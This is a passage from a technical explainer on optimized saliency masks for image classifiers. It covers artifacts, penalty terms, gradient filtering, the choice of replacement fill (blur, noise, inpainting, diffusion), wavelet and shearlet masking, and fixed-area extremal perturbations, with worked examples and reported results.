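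The closest thing to a measurement on vision transformers is a transfer test by Trędowicz and colleagues, whose masks have one value per pixel and no smoothness penalty. They kept the top 10 percent of pixels and used ROAD to fill in the rest from neighbouring pixels. Masks optimized on the small vision transformer gave a class probability of 58.8 percent on that network and 53.6 percent on ConvNeXt-Tiny, which was not used in the optimization. A pattern that exploited the quirks of one network would probably have lost more. However, the result on ConvNeXt-Tiny was only 9.7 points better than the 43.9 percent from keeping random pixels, because ROAD can reconstruct much of an image from an even sample of its pixels.

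### Whether an artifact is a true fact about the model

If marks in the sky make a network miss a maypole, then the network does respond to them. Fong and Vedaldi accept this and call artifacts informative because they explain part of the network's behaviour. Research on adversarial examples strengthens the objection. According to *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020), earlier work found that adversarial examples carry "non-robust features", which help distinguish the classes even though people don't notice them. One can even train a classifier on adversarial examples alone. A mask that looks like dust might therefore have deleted something the network normally uses. Small subsets of pixels that look like nonsense yet support a prediction raise the same possibility.

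Fong and Vedaldi reply that they want to describe the network under normal operating conditions, where images with such artifacts have a negligible chance of occurring. This is a good reason to set artifacts aside when explaining why the network recognized a particular photograph, but not when studying how an attacker could fool it. The same argument counts to some extent against every mask, because a photograph with a blurred or grey hole is also an off-manifold input.

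An artifact's location is another reason not to treat it as an explanation. In the linear example, deleting any 1,000 of the 25,088 positive pixels lowers the score by 1.0, so a mask that selects one such set does not show that those pixels matter more than the others. Similarly, the sky mask shows that certain marks can defeat the classifier, but not that the classifier used the sky to recognize the pole. Testing that would require replacing the sky without drawing anything new in it and checking whether the score falls.

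## Keeping the mask meaningful with penalties and coarse masks

As the linear example showed, a coarse mask leaves much less room for artifacts than a mask with one value per pixel. To discourage artifacts, Fong and Vedaldi's algorithm, often called Meaningful Perturbations after the title of their paper, uses a coarse mask, penalizes ragged shapes and shifts the image slightly at every step.

### The complete algorithm

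For GoogLeNet, the optimizer adjusts a mask m of 28 by 28 cells. The algorithm enlarges this mask eightfold, to the 224 by 224 pixels of the image, and smooths the result with a Gaussian blur whose standard deviation is 5 pixels. If M is the enlarged and smoothed mask, the quantity to minimize is

λ₁·Σ(1 − mᵢ) + λ₂·Σ|mᵢ − mⱼ|^β + E[f(x shifted by τ, then masked by M)]

The first sum is the area penalty and runs over all 784 cells. The second is the smoothness penalty and runs over all pairs of cells that share a side. E is the average over τ, a random shift of 0 to 3 pixels called jitter. The standard settings are λ₁ = 0.0001, λ₂ = 0.01 and β = 3, with the softmax probability as the score and blur as the replacement. Adam, a form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each parameter, takes 300 steps at a learning rate of 0.1, starting from the small central disc described earlier.

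| Part of the algorithm | Failure it guards against |
|---|---|
| Area penalty | Deleting much more than the prediction depends on |
| Smoothness penalty | Scattering the deletion over separate cells |
| 28 by 28 grid | Selecting individual pixels |
| Blur on the enlarged mask | Drawing the hard edges of the cells into the image |
| Random shifts | Relying on an exact alignment of mask and image |
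| Starting disc | Stalling at the full image, where the slope can be close to zero |

Some of these safeguards overlap. If the shifts apply separately to rows and columns, there are 16 possible positions. In the linear example, each value of a pixel-level mask then acts on 16 different random contributions, which mostly cancel, so the largest average fall in the score shrinks from 25.1 to about 5. For the coarse mask, it shrinks only from 2.5 to 2.1, because a shift of 3 pixels hardly moves a block 8 pixels wide.

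The blur weakens isolated cells further. After enlargement and smoothing, a single deleted cell reaches only about 30 percent of full deletion at its strongest point, while the centre of a 5 by 5 block reaches practically 100 percent.

### The smoothness penalty on 25 cells

The smoothness penalty is a form of total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring values. Suppose the optimizer fully deletes 25 cells, all away from the border, and leaves the others at 1. The area penalty is 25 × 0.0001 = 0.0025 wherever the cells lie. If no two of them touch, each differs by 1 from its four neighbours, and the smoothness penalty is 25 × 4 × 0.01 = 1.00. The penalties then total 1.0025, but a probability can fall by at most 1, so this mask is never worthwhile. If the same cells form one 5 by 5 block, only the 20 cell edges along its perimeter separate differing values, and the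 smoothness penalty is 0.20.

The exact figures depend on how one combines the horizontal and vertical differences. Another version takes forward differences, which compare each cell with the one to its right and the one below, and cubes the length of the gradient. At an isolated deleted cell, both differences are 1, so the length is √2 and its cube is 2.83. The cells to the left and above add 1 each, for a total of 4.83. The penalty is then about 1.21 for the scattered cells and about 0.21 for the block.

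The exponent β determines how much a gradual change in the mask adds to the sum. With the standard β = 3, going from 1 to 0 in a single step adds 1, but four steps of 0.25 add only 4 × 0.25³ ≈ 0.06. With β = 1, both would add 1. The standard setting therefore favours broad, soft edges, and anyone who wants a definite region has to choose a threshold.

Cubing also makes the penalty on faint patterns small. A checkerboard of 1 and 0.96 across the whole grid adds a smoothness penalty of only 0.001 with β = 3, compared with 0.6 with β = 1. The blur on the enlarged mask suppresses this checkerboard more than the penalty does, removing more than 95 percent of its contrast.

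Recent papers still use total variation. *EXP-CAM* (2025), which trains a network to produce masks, reports that an area penalty alone often leaves scattered speckles. It combines total variation with a penalty on mask values between 0 and 1, which sharpens the edges. *Activation Matching for Explanation Generation* (2025) and *SSplain* (2025), a method for classifying an eye disease of premature infants, both use the β = 1 version of total variation, which is based on absolute differences.

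*From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) describes a variant of the penalty that multiplies each mask difference by e^(−d²/σ²), where d is the difference in the photograph's pixel values at the same place. The penalty is close to zero where the photograph has a strong edge, so the mask can follow an object's outline with little penalty, while a mask boundary across a flat surface receives the full penalty.

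### When the weights are wrong

With the standard weight, deleting all 784 cells adds an area penalty of only 0.078, so for a confidently classified photograph, blurring the whole image gives a better objective value than leaving it unchanged. The area penalty still keeps the mask small because, leaving smoothness aside, the optimizer restores a cell if doing so raises the probability by less than 0.0001.

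If λ₁ is much lower than this, cells that hardly matter stay deleted and the mask grows too large. If λ₁ is 0.01, deleting 90 cells adds a penalty of 0.9. For a photograph with a probability of 0.9, deleting an object that fills more than about 11 percent of the image then adds more penalty than the drop in probability can offset, so the mask shrinks to a fragment or disappears.

A low λ₂ allows scattered cells again, and a high one produces rounded blobs that spill over the object's outline. The problem is worst for small objects. Fong and Vedaldi noticed that their method failed to highlight very small objects and attributed this to the two penalties. The grid and the blur probably also contribute. To delete an 8 by 8 pixel object almost completely, the mask has to delete about 3 by 3 cells, or nine times the object's area.

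Smoothness also has a drawback for large objects. Kolek and colleagues point out that the pattern relevant to a classifier's decision often overlaps with irrelevant ones, and that a smooth mask can't separate them. For example, it can't keep a wire fence while removing the dog behind it.

No choice of weights suits every image, because the score, the area and the smoothness have no common unit, or are "not commensurate", as Fong and colleagues put it. The 5 by 5 block with sharp edges adds 0.2025 in penalties. Deleting it can lower the total loss if the original probability is 0.9, but not if it is 0.15, even if the block covers the object perfectly. If the score is a logit that can fall by 10, the same weights barely limit the mask. Giving every term the same weight, as *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* does with its five terms, doesn't solve the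 problem, because each term still has its own scale.

Comparing masks by size therefore makes sense only if they were made with the same weights. A larger mask might mean that the evidence is more spread out, or only that λ₁ was lower. Fong and Vedaldi used different settings for their experiments on locating objects, raising λ₁ tenfold, lowering β to 2 and suppressing the five most likely classes together. The later method of extremal perturbations fixes the mask's area instead of penalizing it.

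Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, found that the number of steps, the strength of the blur and the random seed also change the mask. In their tests on 1,735 ImageNet photographs, the number of steps had the largest effect. The standard deviation of the average insertion score was 74 times as large when they varied the number of steps as when they varied the seed. They tried between 10 and 450 steps, so part of this variation presumably comes from runs that stopped very early.

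Bansal and colleagues also found that the starting disc strongly biases the result. Starting from a random mask avoids this but makes the result depend on the seed. Masks were more stable for networks trained to resist adversarial changes, and their optimization converged in about 10 steps. This suggests that the penalties don't fully keep an ordinary network's adversarial sensitivity from affecting the mask.

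### The 2017 tests

Fong and Vedaldi checked for artifacts by simplifying finished masks. They blurred each mask further, applied a threshold to turn it into a plain region, and replaced that region with a constant colour, noise or blur. Across 5,000 ImageNet photographs, GoogLeNet's probability fell quickly with all three replacements as the threshold rose and the region grew. An artifact that depends on fine detail or one particular replacement would probably not survive this test. But deleting any large enough region lowers the probability, so a comparison with arbitrary regions of the same size would have made the result more convincing.

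They then measured how compact the masks were. For each explanation method, they drew the tightest box around the strongest part of its map, blurred the contents and recorded the fall in probability. The optimized masks needed the smallest boxes on average to achieve 80, 90, 95 and 99 percent of the fall caused by blurring the whole image. The masks had an advantage over the competing maps in this test because they had been optimized for a similar goal, on the same network and with the same blur.

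The finding that masks delete animals' eyes more thoroughly than their feet is more independent, because the optimization did not use the eye and foot positions. The starting disc may still have influenced it. If eyes tend to be closer than feet to the centre of a photograph, the disc deletes them more often before optimization begins. Repeating the experiment with random starting masks would show how much of the difference remains.

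The masks were middling at locating whole objects. In about 50,000 photographs, boxes fitted to the masks failed to match the main object 43.1 percent of the time at best, compared with 38.7 percent for the best competing method.

Fong and Vedaldi also used masks to detect adversarial attacks. They created adversarial copies of photographs, computed masks for the clean and altered versions, and trained AlexNet, an older image classifier, to tell the two kinds of mask apart. After training on 4,000 examples, it reached 93.6 percent accuracy on another 1,000, well above what they got with any other type of heat map they tried. Applying the mask to an altered image restored the network's original answer in 40.6 percent of 5,000 cases, and that answer was always among the network's top five.

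The masks are therefore sensitive to adversarial patterns already in the image. The detection experiment does not test whether the masks of clean images contain artifacts of their own.

### Filtering gradients instead of smoothing the mask

Wagner and colleagues objected that all these defences need tuning and limit the mask to smooth or low-resolution shapes. They wanted to show fine structures, such as the tiny haemorrhages that diabetes causes in the retina. Their method, FGVis (fine-grained visual explanations), gives every pixel a separate mask value for each colour channel. It restricts the gradients that the optimizer receives instead of using a smoothness penalty or a coarse grid.

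The restriction applies to the network's activations, the outputs of its individual neurons. Wagner and colleagues treat an active neuron as a sign that a feature, such as an edge or part of an object, is present at a particular place. The masked image should contain no features that the original lacks, so they require each activation to stay between zero and its value on the original image.

If a neuron has an activation of 2 on the original photograph, the gradient passes through it normally as long as its activation on the masked image is between 0 and 2. If the activation rises to 2.3, FGVis sets the gradient through this neuron to zero, so the gradient no longer pushes the activation up. For a neuron that was inactive on the original, the upper limit is zero, so its gradient disappears as soon as the mask activates it. A mask that turned a lizard into a limousine would have to activate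 many such neurons.

Wagner and colleagues' filter operates only while the gradients are being computed, so it doesn't alter the network being explained, as clipping the activations themselves would. It also has no settings, whereas a penalty on violations would have added another weight to set.

FGVis still has an area penalty, and its weight, λ, varies from image to image. For deletion masks, Wagner and colleagues try up to 13 values of λ, from 10⁻⁴ down to 10⁻¹⁰, and stop when the most likely class changes. Each value takes 500 steps, so one explanation can take 6,500. But this procedure ties the choice of λ to a change in the network's prediction, unlike the 2017 method, which used fixed penalty weights.

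### Which artifacts the filter removes

The filter works well against invented evidence, as the test with absent classes showed, but in that test the optimizer started from a fully replaced image and had to add evidence. Most of the masks that Wagner and colleagues show come from deletion, where the filter is much weaker. It allows an activation to fall from 2 to 0 whether the mask covers the feature or disrupts it with a few grey specks, because both results lie within the limits.

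The deletion curve can't show whether this happens. FGVis had an area under the curve of 0.064 on ResNet50, better than the 0.108 for RISE because lower is better. But an artifact that destroys the prediction with very few pixels would also produce a low area, especially since the test used the same grey replacement as the optimization. Kolek and colleagues' count of invented edges would be another useful check, but they did not include FGVis in their comparison.

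Medical images provide better evidence. Wagner and colleagues computed deletion masks for a network that detects diabetic eye disease and compared them with lesions that four experts had marked in 89 retinal images. With a required overlap of 25 percent, the masks matched haemorrhages in 100 percent of the images that contained them and small red dots in 88.4 percent. With a required overlap of 50 percent, the figures were 90.5 and 86.0 percent. The masks clearly mark real lesions, some only a few pixels across. However, this measure ignores marks outside the lesions, so stray specks would not lower the figures.

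The filter does not guarantee protection even against invented evidence, because it leaves the network's output unchanged. Changing a pixel to raise a permitted activation can also raise a forbidden one that depends on the same pixel. The forbidden activation then contributes to the score, and the optimizer gets no signal to reduce it because the gradient through it is zero.

A similar weakness in defenses against adversarial attacks is called gradient masking. According to *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022), hiding the useful gradients doesn't remove the adversarial examples, and an adapted attack can often find them. This matters less for explanations, since nobody is trying to defeat the filter. Users can also run the finished masked image through the network and count the activations outside their limits.

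Some odd patterns remain even with the filter on, such as the grid in masks for ResNet50. *HyenaPixel* (2024) applied FGVis to newer networks and added noise to the input as a further safeguard. In its example photograph of a dog, the ResNet mask still had a checkerboard pattern. Networks with attention layers, which combine information from across the whole image, also highlighted the nearly featureless roof of a house. *HyenaPixel* links this to a known tendency of such networks to store other information in uninformative patches of the image. If that is the cause, the roof pixels do affect the network's output, and a mask without them would look cleaner but be less accurate.

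## Choosing what replaces the removed content

Smoothness penalties and gradient filters limit the shape of a mask, but the result still depends on what fills the removed region. Fong and Vedaldi tried three simple fills, each of which erases something different. Other researchers have since used generative models to produce a plausible fill, or applied the mask to something other than pixels.

### Constant, noise and blur

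For a pixel u with mask value m(u), the three fills give the network these values:

- constant: m(u)·x(u) + (1 − m(u))·μ, where μ is a fixed colour, usually an average one
- noise: m(u)·x(u) + (1 − m(u))·η(u), where η(u) is a separate random draw for each pixel
- blur: a weighted average of the pixels around u, with Gaussian weights of standard deviation σ₀·(1 − m(u))

Fong and Vedaldi set σ₀ to 10 pixels. Their paper gives the blur width as σ₀·m(u), which contradicts their convention that a mask value of 1 keeps a pixel. Taken literally, this formula would let the optimizer blur the whole photograph without any area penalty. Fong and colleagues later published the corrected form above.

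This blur gives the same result as mixing the photograph with a blurred copy when the mask is 0 or 1, but the two differ at values in between. For stripes that repeat every 20 pixels, the narrower blur at m = 0.5 leaves 29 percent of the contrast, while an even mix with the blurred copy leaves about 50 percent because half of the sharp original remains.

Replacing a region with a constant value removes its colour and texture, but the change is only as large as the difference between the region and that value. Replacing a pixel of brightness 0.52 with a mean of 0.50 changes it by 0.02, while replacing it with black changes it by 0.52, or 26 times as much. In a linear classifier, the effect on the score is proportional to this change, so a grey object can look unimportant because the fill is also grey.

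Cleverer colour rules don't reliably solve this. *Inpainting Insights* (Lindl, Chaves and Garreau, 2026) tested eight colour rules, including black, the image's average colour and the colours of neighbouring patches. It used them in LIME, a method that hides random sets of image patches and fits a linear model to the resulting scores. In a photograph that the network classified as "band-aid", none of the eight rules made the band-aid the most important patch. Lindl and colleagues observe that LIME works poorly when the fill resembles the original patch, or when the patch's outline reveals what was there.

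Blur leaves flat regions intact and keeps coarse colour. With σ₀ = 10, it removes more than 99 percent of the contrast of stripes that repeat every 20 pixels, but only 18 percent if they repeat every 100 pixels. The remaining detail can be enough for a classifier to recognise the image. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (Agarwal and Nguyen, 2019) reports that after 2,000 photographs were completely blurred, the average probability of the correct class was still 0.32, compared with 0.001 for a random guess.

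Noise destroys detail and colour but adds a fine texture. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2, neighbouring pixels in a previously smooth sky typically differ by about 0.28.

Agarwal and Nguyen also compared the fills on 1,000 photographs of birds. They outlined each bird with a segmentation model, filled the outline and ran a classifier to identify the species. The classifier was right for 92.3 percent of the originals, 26.4 percent of the blurred versions, 13.3 percent of the grey ones and 4.4 percent of the noisy ones. Accuracy was 8.9 percent when the outline was filled by an inpainting model, a network that draws plausible content into a hole. Noise lowered accuracy the most, but a bird-shaped patch of static may confuse the classifier for reasons unrelated to the missing bird.

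### The off-manifold problem

Let x′ be a realistic photograph of the same scene without the content that the mask removes. The fall in the score then has two parts:

f(x) − f[m] = (f(x) − f(x′)) + (f(x′) − f[m])

The first bracket is the effect of losing the evidence, and the second is the network's response to an unusual (off-manifold) image, such as a half-blurred photograph. Mask optimization uses only their sum, and x′ is rarely available.

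The replacement itself can have a large effect. In one photograph tested by Agarwal and Nguyen, the probability of "freight car" was 0.832. Covering part of the car with a grey square lowered it to 0.391, but greying out patches of the background, with the car still in view, lowered it to 0.003. They also slid a grey square across 1,000 images. When the square was entirely outside the box around the object, the probability changed by 0.09 on average, compared with 0.04 when an inpainting model filled the same square. If the 0.04 is the effect of losing the context, more than half of the grey square's effect came from the square itself.

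Agarwal and Nguyen ran LIME on 200 photographs, greying out parts of each to make 500 masked versions. For about a fifth of these 100,000 images, the classifier recognized the pattern of the mask, and its top label was one of just three classes: "jigsaw puzzle", "maze" and "hen-of-the-wood", a frilly grey fungus.

Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, proposed averaging the score over the plausible contents of the removed region, weighted by how likely each is given the rest of the image. Suppose a hidden patch would contain a dog with probability 0.3 and grass with probability 0.7, and the score is 0.9 with the dog and 0.1 with the grass. The average is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34. Filling the patch with grey instead gives the score of an image with neither the dog nor the grass in that patch.

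### FIDO

Chang and colleagues' method, FIDO ("fill in the dropout"), uses an inpainting model to supply the plausible contents. An inpainting model needs each pixel marked as either present or missing, but an ordinary mask value of 0.6 mixes 60 percent of the original with the fill. FIDO therefore learns a probability θ of keeping each cell of a 56 by 56 grid, so a cell with a θ of 0.8 is kept in 80 percent of random draws.

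At each step, FIDO draws a batch of on/off masks from these probabilities, inpaints the dropped cells and scores the results. An on/off draw has no slope, so the optimizer uses a smooth approximation to it when it computes gradients. The probabilities start at 0.5 and change over 300 batches, which took about a minute per image on one graphics card. For preservation, the quantity to minimize is the average over the draws of

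λ·Σzᵢ − log(p/(1 − p))

where zᵢ is 1 for a kept element and p is the class probability. (The paper prints the area penalties for deletion and preservation the wrong way round for its own convention.)

Chang and colleagues ran FIDO with six fills on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. They scored the results with Dabkowski and Gal's saliency metric, which crops the image to the tightest box around the selected region, enlarges the crop and computes log(area) − log(p), counting any area below 5 percent as 5 percent. Cropping needs no fill, so the metric doesn't favour any of the six. They also counted how often the box failed to match a human-drawn one, and lower is better on both measures.

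| Fill | Saliency metric | Localization error |
|---|---|---|
| Mean colour | 0.836 | 53.1% |
| Blur | 0.766 | 51.6% |
| Random colour with noise | 0.728 | 50.8% |
| Average of nearby kept pixels | 0.543 | 46.7% |
| Variational autoencoder | 0.433 | 50.2% |
| Inpainting network (GAN) | −0.021 | 57.0% |

The inpainting network gave by far the most concentrated regions, better even than the human-drawn boxes, which scored 0.392. It was also the worst at matching those boxes, which is unsurprising if the classifier needs only a small part of the object. Averaging nearby pixels beat all three standard fills on both measures, with almost no extra computation.

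The generator alone does not explain FIDO's result. Chang and colleagues used the same inpainting network with Fong and Vedaldi's method by thresholding the continuous mask. On 1,000 images, this combination scored between 0.535 and 1.426 on the saliency metric, depending on the threshold, while FIDO scored −0.092 (lower is better).

### Inpainting the object or the background

Chang and colleagues saw more artifacts with deletion than with preservation, and used preservation for most of their experiments. They suspected that deletion is too easy, because raising the probability of any of the other 999 classes lowers the target class's probability.

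Agarwal and Nguyen came to the opposite conclusion. Preservation requires the inpainting model to generate a whole background around an isolated object, but the model was trained to fill holes from their surroundings, as deletion requires. When they tried preservation on 50 bird photographs, the model added feathers and beaks to the background.

Their own method, MP2-G, therefore uses deletion. It starts with the full image and a grid of 28 by 28 cells, removes the two cells with the largest gradients at each step, and stops when the class probability reaches chance. It has no smoothness penalty, area weight or fixed number of steps. Each inpainting fill took 0.2 seconds on a graphics card. With one fill per step, removing all 784 cells takes 392 fills, so one explanation needs at most about 78 seconds of inpainting.

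Agarwal and Nguyen also ran the same search with blur, which separates the effect of the search from that of the fill. Localization error was 29.4 percent for Fong and Vedaldi's method, 24.4 percent for the new search with blur and 24.0 percent with inpainting, so nearly all of the improvement came from the search. The area under the deletion curve, where lower is better, was 0.165, 0.153 and 0.131 for the same three methods, so inpainting contributed more than the search on this measure. That result is fairly convincing because the test greyed out pixels, which gives no advantage to a mask optimized with inpainting.

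FIDO had a localization error of 27.9 percent in this comparison, far below the 57.0 percent that Chang and colleagues reported. The two papers used different images and different thresholds for drawing the boxes, so their figures can't be compared directly.

Studies disagree on whether inpainting makes explanations more stable than colour fills do. Agarwal and Nguyen found that inpainting made LIME's explanations more consistent between random seeds than grey fills did. Lindl and colleagues explained each of 100 images ten times and found the reverse. Agreement between the rankings, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.889 when each patch was filled with its own average colour, 0.852 with a recent inpainting model called LaMa and 0.723 with an older one. Lindl and colleagues suggest that inpainting adds variation because what the model draws in one patch depends on which other patches are missing.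 The two studies used different colour fills, which may explain part of the disagreement.

### When the generator redraws the object

An inpainting model can put back what the mask removed. In one of Lindl and colleagues' examples, a mask covered three rose hips but missed a few pixels at their edges. The inpainting model, LaMa, redrew the rose hips from those pixels, so the image hardly changed. Widening the mask by 8 pixels made LaMa paint background instead, and the classifier's confidence dropped sharply. But wider masks also cover parts of neighbouring patches. Averaged over 100 images, the saliency metric was best when masks were widened by 3 pixels, and it was worse with 8 pixels than with no widening.

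*Cartoon Explanations of Image Classifiers* (Kolek, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) describes a deeper version of this problem that careful masking can't solve. In its example, a generator always draws a car when its input contains a traffic light. If the optimizer leaves the car out of a preservation mask, we can't tell whether the classifier ignored the car or the generator drew a new one.

A perfect generator would not help either. Suppose the classifier's score is 1 if a car is visible and 0 otherwise, and 90 percent of real scenes with a traffic light also contain a car. Keeping only the traffic light and inpainting the rest gives an average score of 0.9, so the traffic light looks almost sufficient. Removing only the car lowers the average score from 1 to 0.9, so the car looks almost irrelevant. A grey fill would give a score of 0 in both cases, which correctly identifies the car.

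A generated fill therefore changes what the explanation measures. It shows which parts of the picture, together with what the generator has learned about the world, determine the classifier's answer. Chang and colleagues reply that a classifier's behaviour on unnatural inputs is ill-defined, so an explanation that relies on them is unsatisfactory, but they accept that their method can only be as good as its generator. Both arguments have merit, and I don't think better generators will settle the disagreement, because they will also be better at redrawing the evidence the mask removed.

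### Diffusion models

Diffusion models, which produce an image by removing noise in many small steps, now make the most realistic fills. Recent work mostly applies them to regions that another method has chosen. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) uses one such model, Stable Diffusion, to remove or replace objects and backgrounds in drone images. A separate segmentation model provides the outlines.

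*Don't Just Look, Intervene* (2026) applies Stable Diffusion 2 to systems that answer questions about images. A segmentation model proposes about seven regions per image. For each region, a language model lists what should and shouldn't appear there to make the correct answer false, and the diffusion model repaints the region to match. This avoids a weakness of blur, which can leave a region's meaning intact. But a fill designed to contradict the answer adds new evidence as well as removing the old, so if the system's answer changes, either the addition or the removal could be the cause.

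Text prompts bring other limits. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) tests finished heat maps by using Stable Diffusion to repaint the patches they mark as most relevant, so that they show the classifier's second-choice class. It has to leave out classes that Stable Diffusion can't draw well, including some fine-grained ImageNet categories. It also repaints at most half of the image, because Stable Diffusion often just adds another object when given a larger area.

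Speed is probably the main reason diffusion hasn't replaced simpler fills inside the optimization loop. FIDO's 300 batches of four masks need 1,200 fills, which would take 20 minutes per image at one second per fill. Lindl and colleagues chose LaMa over diffusion for this reason. Their LIME explanations took about 12 seconds each with LaMa, 9 seconds with the older inpainting model and 4 seconds with plain colours.

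LaMa's fills were also much more realistic as measured by the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the features a network extracts from real and altered images. The distance (lower is better) was 6.7 for LaMa, 30.5 for plain colours and 56.5 for the older model. By this measure, an inpainting model's fills can evidently be less realistic than flat patches of colour, at least when many scattered patches are missing.

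### Rate-distortion explanations

Instead of looking for one good fill, Macdonald, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions*, require the score to survive random fills. Let S be the set of kept elements and let y agree with x on S and be random elsewhere. The expected distortion is

D(S) = E[½(f(x) − f(y))²]

and the best explanation is the smallest S whose distortion stays below a limit ε. The name comes from lossy compression, where a short description of a signal is good if the reconstruction is close. Here the kept pixels are the description, and only the classifier's score has to be close.

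The distortion equals half the squared error of the average score plus half the variance of the score. The variance term makes the distortion positive when individual fills change the score, even if the average matches the original. For example, if the original score is 0.8 and half the fills give 1.0 while the other half give 0.6, the average is still 0.8, but the variance is 0.04, so the distortion is 0.02.

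Macdonald and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee finding the smallest set, or even one much closer to it in size than the full input. Their proof uses specially constructed functions, so it doesn't show that ordinary photographs are this hard. Still, nobody should expect a general guarantee that an optimized mask is the smallest one.

In practice, the method relaxes S to a mask m and minimizes D(m) + λ·Σmᵢ by gradient descent, filling the removed pixels with random values that match the mean and variance of the training data. It estimates the distortion by passing means and variances through the network layer by layer instead of sampling. On 50 handwritten digits and 50 small colour photographs, its masks lowered the distortion fastest when only a few pixels were kept. When more pixels were kept, other methods sometimes did better on the photographs.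 For a handwritten 6, the mask marked the area at the top that distinguishes it from a 0 or an 8.

The mask in this framework does not have to act on pixels. *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Black-box Model Decisions* (2021) applies the framework to images, audio and physical simulations of cities.

### Masking wavelets and shearlets

CartoonX, the method of Kolek and colleagues, masks an image's wavelet coefficients, which describe how brightness changes at each place, scale and direction. For example, a row of four pixels might have the values 0.85, 0.75, 0.25 and 0.15, with an average of 0.5. The two halves average 0.8 and 0.2, a coarse difference of 0.6, and the two pixels within each half have a fine difference of 0.1. Setting the fine differences to zero gives 0.8, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2, which removes the texture and keeps the edge. A pixel mask can't do this because it keeps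 or replaces each pixel's texture and edge together.

CartoonX replaces the masked coefficients with random noise whose mean and spread match those of the image at the same scale. It minimizes the distortion plus a penalty on the number of coefficients kept. Sharp detail needs more coefficients than smooth areas do, so any sharp detail that remains was probably important to the classifier.

CartoonX produces a simplified picture rather than a heat map, and the classifier should give it the same label as the original. In a photograph labelled "sports car", CartoonX blurred out the dogs and the other car. The simplified picture can also suggest why a network made a mistake. One network labelled a man holding a dog as "diaper", and in the simplified picture the dog looks like a baby. This interpretation is subjective, though, and Kolek and colleagues also show pictures they could find no meaning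 in. CartoonX took 45 seconds per image, compared with 34 seconds for the same method on pixels.

CartoonX often left blurry areas that were hard to interpret. Kolek and colleagues addressed this in ShearletX by adding a penalty on the total brightness of the explanation. They also replaced wavelets with shearlets, which describe edges with fewer coefficients because they are long, thin and tilted at many angles. In a photograph of a child playing a harp, ShearletX kept the harp and removed the child, whereas smooth masks and other heat maps could not separate the two.

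They also proved that masking shearlet coefficients cannot create new edges in an idealized continuous image. At an edge, the coefficients shrink slowly towards finer scales, while elsewhere they shrink quickly. Multiplying the coefficients by mask values between 0 and 1 can't slow that shrinking, so no edge can appear where there was none.

The proof covers the picture shown to the reader, which contains only the kept coefficients. During optimization, the classifier receives a version with noise in place of the other coefficients, and that noise can contain edges. The hallucination score, which counts invented edges, also applies to the displayed picture. On 500 images, ShearletX scored somewhat higher than very smooth pixel masks but far lower than unconstrained ones. It also retained more class probability than smooth masks did for the amount of image information it kept. It was slower,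 taking 54 seconds per image compared with 12 for a smooth mask.

Both methods avoid inpainting by design, so the classifier still receives off-manifold inputs. They limit the patterns the mask can create, but they can't remove the noise's effect on the network.

### How to choose

The fill can usually change while the rest of the method stays the same, since Covert and colleagues treat it as a separate choice in their scheme. Some methods for time series, however, learn the fill together with the mask. The fully replaced image is worth running through the network before any optimization. If the class keeps a probability of 0.32, as it did on average with blur, the fill still contains evidence for that class. If the network confidently predicts "maze", it is reacting to the fill.

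A constant colour is a reasonable choice when colour may matter, if it differs clearly from the object's colour. For a grey object, black or white is better than the mean. Blur suits questions about shape and texture, and makes the mask less likely to create false edges. Inpainting makes sense when the question is how the classifier would respond to a realistic alternative scene and the generator works well on that kind of image. The fills should be inspected by eye, because the mask doesn't show whether the generator has redrawn the object. When the relevant pattern overlaps with an irrelevant one, a shearlet mask can separate them.

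The optimization should be run again with a different kind of fill. Blur and a constant make a good pair because they fail in different ways. If a deletion mask marks a region when the fill is a constant but not when it is blur, the classifier may depend on the region's colour, which blur preserves, or the constant may have produced an artifact. Changing the region's colour while keeping its texture helps distinguish these two explanations. For SEAMS, Trędowicz and colleagues instead combine three kinds of fill in a single replacement, which is convenient but hides such disagreements.

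Scoring each finished mask with the other fill also helps, as in the test for artifacts. Two masks that look different may both work with either fill, which suggests redundant evidence. If a mask works only with the fill used to optimize it, anyone who publishes the mask should name that fill. Deletion and insertion curves need a fill of their own, which should also be named.

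## Fixing the area with extremal perturbations

The size of a mask from the 2017 method depends on the weight λ, whatever fills the masked region. The 2019 method by Fong and colleagues fixes the area first, so the optimizer no longer trades area against the score. The method searches for the highest-scoring mask among all sufficiently smooth masks that keep, say, 10 percent of the image, then repeats the search for other areas.

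### Finding the smallest sufficient area

For an image of N pixels and a fixed share a, the preservation version of the problem is

m_a = the smooth mask with Σmᵢ = a·N that gives the highest f[m]

where everything outside the mask is blurred. The deletion version uses the same constraint but minimizes f[1 − m], so the selected region has mask values near 1 in both versions.

A mask for a single area doesn't show how much of the image the classifier needs. To find that out, Fong and colleagues choose a target score f₀, usually the logit of the original image, and sweep the area:

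a* = the smallest a for which f[m_a] ≥ f₀

For the porcupine photograph, the score passed its original value at about 15 percent of the image, but 20 percent was the smallest tested area that reached the target, so a* is 20 percent. Blurring the selected 20 percent lowered the score about as much as blurring the whole photograph.

### The area loss

Gradient descent can't easily enforce a strict area constraint, so Fong and colleagues turn the constraint into a loss. Penalising the squared difference between Σmᵢ and a·N isn't enough, because a uniformly grey mask can have zero penalty without selecting anything. Counting the values close to 1 would exclude the grey mask, but it would require choosing a threshold for "close".

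To fix the area, the extremal perturbations method sorts the mask values from lowest to highest and compares them with a target vector. For a mask with N values that should cover a fraction a of the image, the target has (1 − a)·N zeros followed by a·N ones, which is what a fully binary mask of that area looks like after sorting. The loss is the sum of the squared differences.

With ten pixels and a = 0.3, the target is seven zeros and three ones. Both masks in the table sum to 3.

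| Position after sorting | 1–5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | |
| Selective mask | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 0.06 |
| Grey mask | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 2.10 |

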